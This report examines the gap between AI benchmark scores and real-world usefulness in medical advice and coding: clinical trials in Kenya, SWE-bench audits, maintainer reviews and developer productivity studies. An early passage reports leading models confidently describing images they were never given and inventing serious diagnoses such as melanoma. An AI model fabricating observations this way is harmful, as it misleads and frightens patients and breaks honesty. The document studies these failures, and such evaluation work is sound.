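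The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 microscopy questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15%. That is worse than random guessing, which suggests that the model's expectations lead it to the wrong answer on the remaining questions. The 15% therefore understates how well GPT-5.1 reads images, while the original 62% overstated it. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered questions only to compare the models used in the filtering. Filtering changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

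A model that answers without an image can also be dangerous in use. When the researchers asked about images they had not supplied, the leading models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses were skewed towards serious illnesses, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, the patient could still receive a frightening diagnosis. An accuracy score would not reveal this problem, because benchmark questions normally come with images.

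### Language models in working clinics

Clinicians know which facts matter and can recognise bad advice, so they may get more from a language model than the public does. The largest tests so far took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, see most of the patients there. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer must read a red warning before continuing.

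*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI staff, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, so relying on automatic ratings would have overestimated the benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

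Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
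|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Experts rated the diagnosis appropriate | | | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Experts rated the treatment plan appropriate | | | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

The experts clearly preferred the records of officers who had the tool, but patients' outcomes did not differ significantly. Treatment failure was slightly more common in the AI group before adjustment and less common after it. The groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, which may explain the reversal. The adjusted result is compatible with a large reduction in failures or a small increase.

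NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a summary from a research centre involved in the trial, describes higher expert ratings as better clinical decision-making. But the experts rated written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings without changing treatment. The trial found no improvement in several decisions it measured separately, including correct use of antibiotics and diagnosis of high blood pressure.

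Officers also often did not follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the officer's choice to follow or reject the advice was justified in 28%.

The main outcome could also have missed real benefits. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement, and two weeks is too short for many missed diagnoses to cause visible harm. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. If she had, the infant might well have seemed no worse 14 days later.

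*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Abaluck and co-authors in which health workers reconsidered their diagnoses and choice of tests after getting an LLM's advice. The notes they wrote with its help got more favourable ratings, but the workers became no better at giving tests for conditions such as malaria to the patients who needed them.

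### How much a better benchmark could fix

Raman and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks depend on two kinds of assumption. *Task assumptions* are about the conversation, for example that patients write as doctors do and put everything in one message. *Outcome assumptions* are about what happens afterwards, for example that patients follow the advice, or that experts' ratings track patients' health. Developers can test task assumptions, but not outcome assumptions, by collecting real conversations.

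They illustrate this by splitting up the Oxford study's 61-point drop in naming a relevant condition.

| Test conditions | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written scenario, model answers | 95% | |
| Single message written by a patient, model answers | 83% | 12 points |
| Full conversation with a patient, model answers | 64% | 19 points |
| Full conversation, patient gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

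By this estimate, a more realistic benchmark would have revealed about half of the drop. The split is uncertain. Bean and colleagues counted a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, which would attribute 26 points of the drop to the conversation and 35 to what participants did with it. Raman and colleagues present their figures as an illustration from one study and do not expect them to hold elsewhere.

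The third row is also relevant to the dispute over ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect chatbots to do better in real conversations than in their single-message tests, because users can clarify what they mean. In the Oxford data, the models were less accurate in full conversations than on single messages. Newer models may handle long conversations better, but a developer should test this before relying on it.

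The Kenyan trial supports the argument about outcomes more strongly than the Oxford study does. Its expert ratings came from visits by real patients, yet they did not show whether those patients recovered. The Oxford participants were only imagining their symptoms, so applying that study's result to sick people requires a further assumption.

Companies replace their models faster than trials can produce results. The Oxford results appeared 16 months after the last participant took part, and the Kenyan results almost a year after the last patient enrolled. Raman and colleagues propose testing in stages, with cheap checks on real conversations first and trials only for the assumptions that matter most and lack evidence. They also want a shared database of findings from earlier trials, where a developer could look up facts such as how often patients follow a chatbot's advice. The database would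 save time only if people respond to a new model much as they did to the old one, which nobody has yet shown. Raman and colleagues see less need for these measures in coding, where they think tests represent real use.

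## Coding tests and code that maintainers accept

Anyone can check whether a program works by running it, which is much quicker than checking medical advice by waiting to see whether a patient recovers. But other programmers also have to read, build on and repair the code later, and code that runs correctly can still make that harder.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of AI coding after its release in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Anyone can propose a change to these projects, known as a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it. Each problem is a real bug or request that the project has since dealt with. The model receives the written description and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change.

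OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of automated tests that score the model's change to the code. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second set already passed and should still pass, which guards against breaking something else. The model sees neither set and gets credit only if every test passes.

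Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that is just as good may fail them. The tests also don't check whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, comes with documentation or leaves unrelated files unchanged.

### Correct code rejected and old answers remembered

OpenAI helped create the benchmark by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three engineers reviewing each problem. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that were kept, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem in the audit, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

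In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original solution that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a model that fixes the fault but gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one pull request had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The problem description covered only the third, but the tests checked all three.

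The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

These flaws make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found that models had memorized parts of the test, which makes them look better. The problems and their solutions are public, and models train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

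A model can pass even an unfair test if it has memorized the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's later release notes.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems without such knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Near that ceiling, a few extra points could come from memory as easily as from skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

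OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was weak tests that let incomplete fixes through, which could explain about nine of those points. At least five would have to come from tasks with other faults, such as tests for unstated requirements. A model might pass those by guessing well or by having seen the solution.

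### What maintainers made of code that passed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, checked whether code that passes such tests is good enough to use. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that fixing a passing change would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that a typical task took a human from scratch.

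That sample was very small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses in a larger study using 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, and were not told which changes were written by humans and which by models.

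The human changes matter because reviewers are inconsistent. All of these changes had already been merged into the project, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose code was accepted as often as the original human code would score 100%.

The models passed the automated tests in about 56% of their attempts. Maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or just over 30% after the adjustment. METR estimates the average gap at 24 percentage points (standard error 2.7) and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass, even allowing for maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The data are compatible with a baseline between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted rate between 26% and 38%, still well below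 56%.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. They rejected others because the code broke something else or did not fix the problem, even though it had passed every test. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models.

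Maintainers in the study looked at failed attempts on 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's audit instead covered problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. Most of the code in the older models' ordinary failures was probably just wrong.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made their standard more lenient than usual.

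### A benchmark that grades for merging

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning that they would not merge a change that failed one.

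Automated tests still check whether the code works, but a language model can first adapt them to the names the agent chose, which avoids the problem with names like `get_annotation`. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. Other checks limit how much the agent may change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A change that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero, and any other change earns points for the criteria it meets.

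Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Its tasks give fewer explicit instructions than those in most benchmarks, so an agent may have to notice, for example, that the bug it was asked to fix also exists in neighbouring code.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
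| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A change can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share of changes that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score.

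The graders also need checking, so Cognition has each task's author try to get a passing grade with deliberately bad code, and then to write a good solution that the criteria wrongly reject. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separate them, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task. These steps should catch many faults, but they mostly test the criteria against the judgement of the people who wrote or approved them.

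Lu and colleagues also describe their accuracy figure in two ways. They first claim a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and later claim 81% fewer misclassifications, which would include false negatives, than other leading benchmarks. Both claims depend on someone judging which attempts deserved to pass. That judgment would be most convincing if it came from maintainers who had not written the criteria and did not see the grades, as in METR's study. They could also review human changes, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of those their own projects had accepted.

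The standard is also stricter in places than the one the projects applied. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits found faults in the merged code. Lu and colleagues describe a task where Claude Opus 4.8's code behaved identically to the preferred version but failed a blocker because a future edit elsewhere could make the two behave differently. A careful maintainer might well insist on the preferred version, but another might accept the model's code.

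Cognition makes SWE-2, so it has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 64% cheaper. But in version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the table. Epoch AI's page *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

### Whether AI saves developers time

Whether maintainers merge a change is still only a proxy measure if the aim is to produce software faster. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

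The slowdown surprised METR and other experts because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. If someone still has to read code that passes its tests and then spend half an hour repairing it, much of the expected time saving disappears. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), the developers thought AI had sped them up.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results and explained why they did not trust them.

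| | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that AI had started to save time, though both later intervals include zero. The larger problem was who took part and what they worked on. More developers now refused to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours on their own.

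Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits all six tasks that AI doesn't speed up but only one of the four that it does, the trial measures a saving of 11%, from 28 hours to 25. Randomisation gives the right answer for the seven submitted tasks, and a larger trial in which developers chose tasks the same way would give the same 11%. As with defendants whom judges detained, the missing cases differ from the recorded ones in the very thing being measured.

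Becker and colleagues think their estimate is probably a lower bound for these developers. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, adjusted for the missing tasks and people using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, and estimated a 20% speedup. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also had trouble reporting how long a task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, so tasks that took the same time could involve different amounts of work.

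Surveys avoid the need to find people willing to work without AI, but METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The first trial showed that people's impressions can be very wrong.

### The evidence at the end of 2026

The models in these trials are now well behind the best ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" in the title of their paper.

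METR has started to avoid the selection problem by giving everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which makes recruitment easier, but the pilot cannot measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, which has a clear measure of success, and AI tends to do best on tasks of that kind.

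Another METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed benchmark results, so the benchmarks' weaknesses also affect this measure of productivity. Outsiders can check little of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

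Faster coding may not lead to more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports on a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more new software. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong, and those steps may now limit how much software gets released.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

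Few benchmark developers even report how precise their scores are. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that Bean and co-authors reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The main set of FrontierCode 1.1 has 100 tasks. If they are a sample of the coding work that people care about, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 5 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of that noise, but SWE-2's one-point deficit against Claude Fable 5.1 could still easily be due to chance.

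A precise score may also measure the wrong thing. Social scientists check construct validity partly by comparing measures. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees strongly with other measures of the same concept, and *discriminant validity* if it agrees less with measures of different concepts. For example, two reasoning tests should rank models similarly, and a test of social bias should rank them differently.

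Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, using the results of 53 models. They grouped benchmarks that claim to measure similar concepts and calculated how closely each pair ranked the models. When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's positions on the two benchmarks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

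Safety benchmarks often failed the first check, because those that claimed to measure the same concept frequently ranked the models quite differently. Their developers may have meant different things by a word such as "bias". Capability benchmarks failed the second, because tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as strongly as with other tests of reasoning. In some cases, two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than two benchmarks for the same concept.

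The clearest example is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Its accuracy score ranked models in an order closer to that of reasoning benchmarks than to that of other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a model could appear less biased because it had become better at reasoning.

Weak agreement between two benchmarks does not show which one is flawed, and both might be valid measures of different kinds of bias. Capability tests agree strongly partly because of the models chosen. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a model a thousand times larger will usually score higher on both reasoning and knowledge. Scores on the two kinds of test might agree less among models of similar strength. Desai and colleagues left out tasks with more than one turn, so their results provide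 little evidence about coding agents.

### When a ranking is enough

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, defends benchmarks while accepting that they are badly flawed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning" and describes his research into why they have driven progress despite their faults. The article's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark made of photographs. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet so clearly that it set off the boom in deep learning.

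Models scored lower on the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, but they ranked in the same order. So researchers who had used the original test set to choose the better of two methods had mostly chosen correctly.

The two versions of FrontierCode show a similar pattern. Scores fell by 9 to 27 points between them, so neither version's scores can be read as the proportion of coding work that a model does well. The rankings were more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and the top two models kept their places. The exception was SWE-2, which moved three places. Cognition built it from Kimi K3, whose score fell by almost the same amount, so a weakness inherited from Kimi K3 is a likelier explanation for SWE-2's drop than special preparation for the older test. SWE-2 also came first of seven models on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 92.8%. On the harder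 Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 27.3%, less than half the score of GPT-6 Astra, which it had beaten on the earlier version.

A benchmark still ranks models correctly when its faults affect them all equally. Suppose two models correctly solve 50% and 40% of problems, but overly strict tests reject a fifth of each model's correct solutions. They score 40% and 32%, so both scores are too low but the order is right. If the second model has also memorised the answers to a further 10% of the problems, it scores 42% and moves ahead. Memorised answers are therefore more likely to distort rankings than overly strict tests are, unless all the models were trained on the same material.

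A test can also rank models in the wrong order if they differ in something it doesn't measure. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of METR's 95 problems and Claude 4 Opus on 60, but maintainers found GPT-5's code considerably weaker in quality. Removing questions that models could answer without the image changed the order of the models on two of three medical benchmarks.

A programmer who has already decided to use one of two models needs only a ranking to choose between them, if the gap is larger than chance would produce and the tests resemble the programmer's work. A company cannot work out from a ranking how many reviewers it will still need, or whether the best model's code can be merged without human review. OpenAI uses coding evaluations in safety decisions about whether to release a model, and for those decisions it needs to know what the model can do, regardless of how it ranks.
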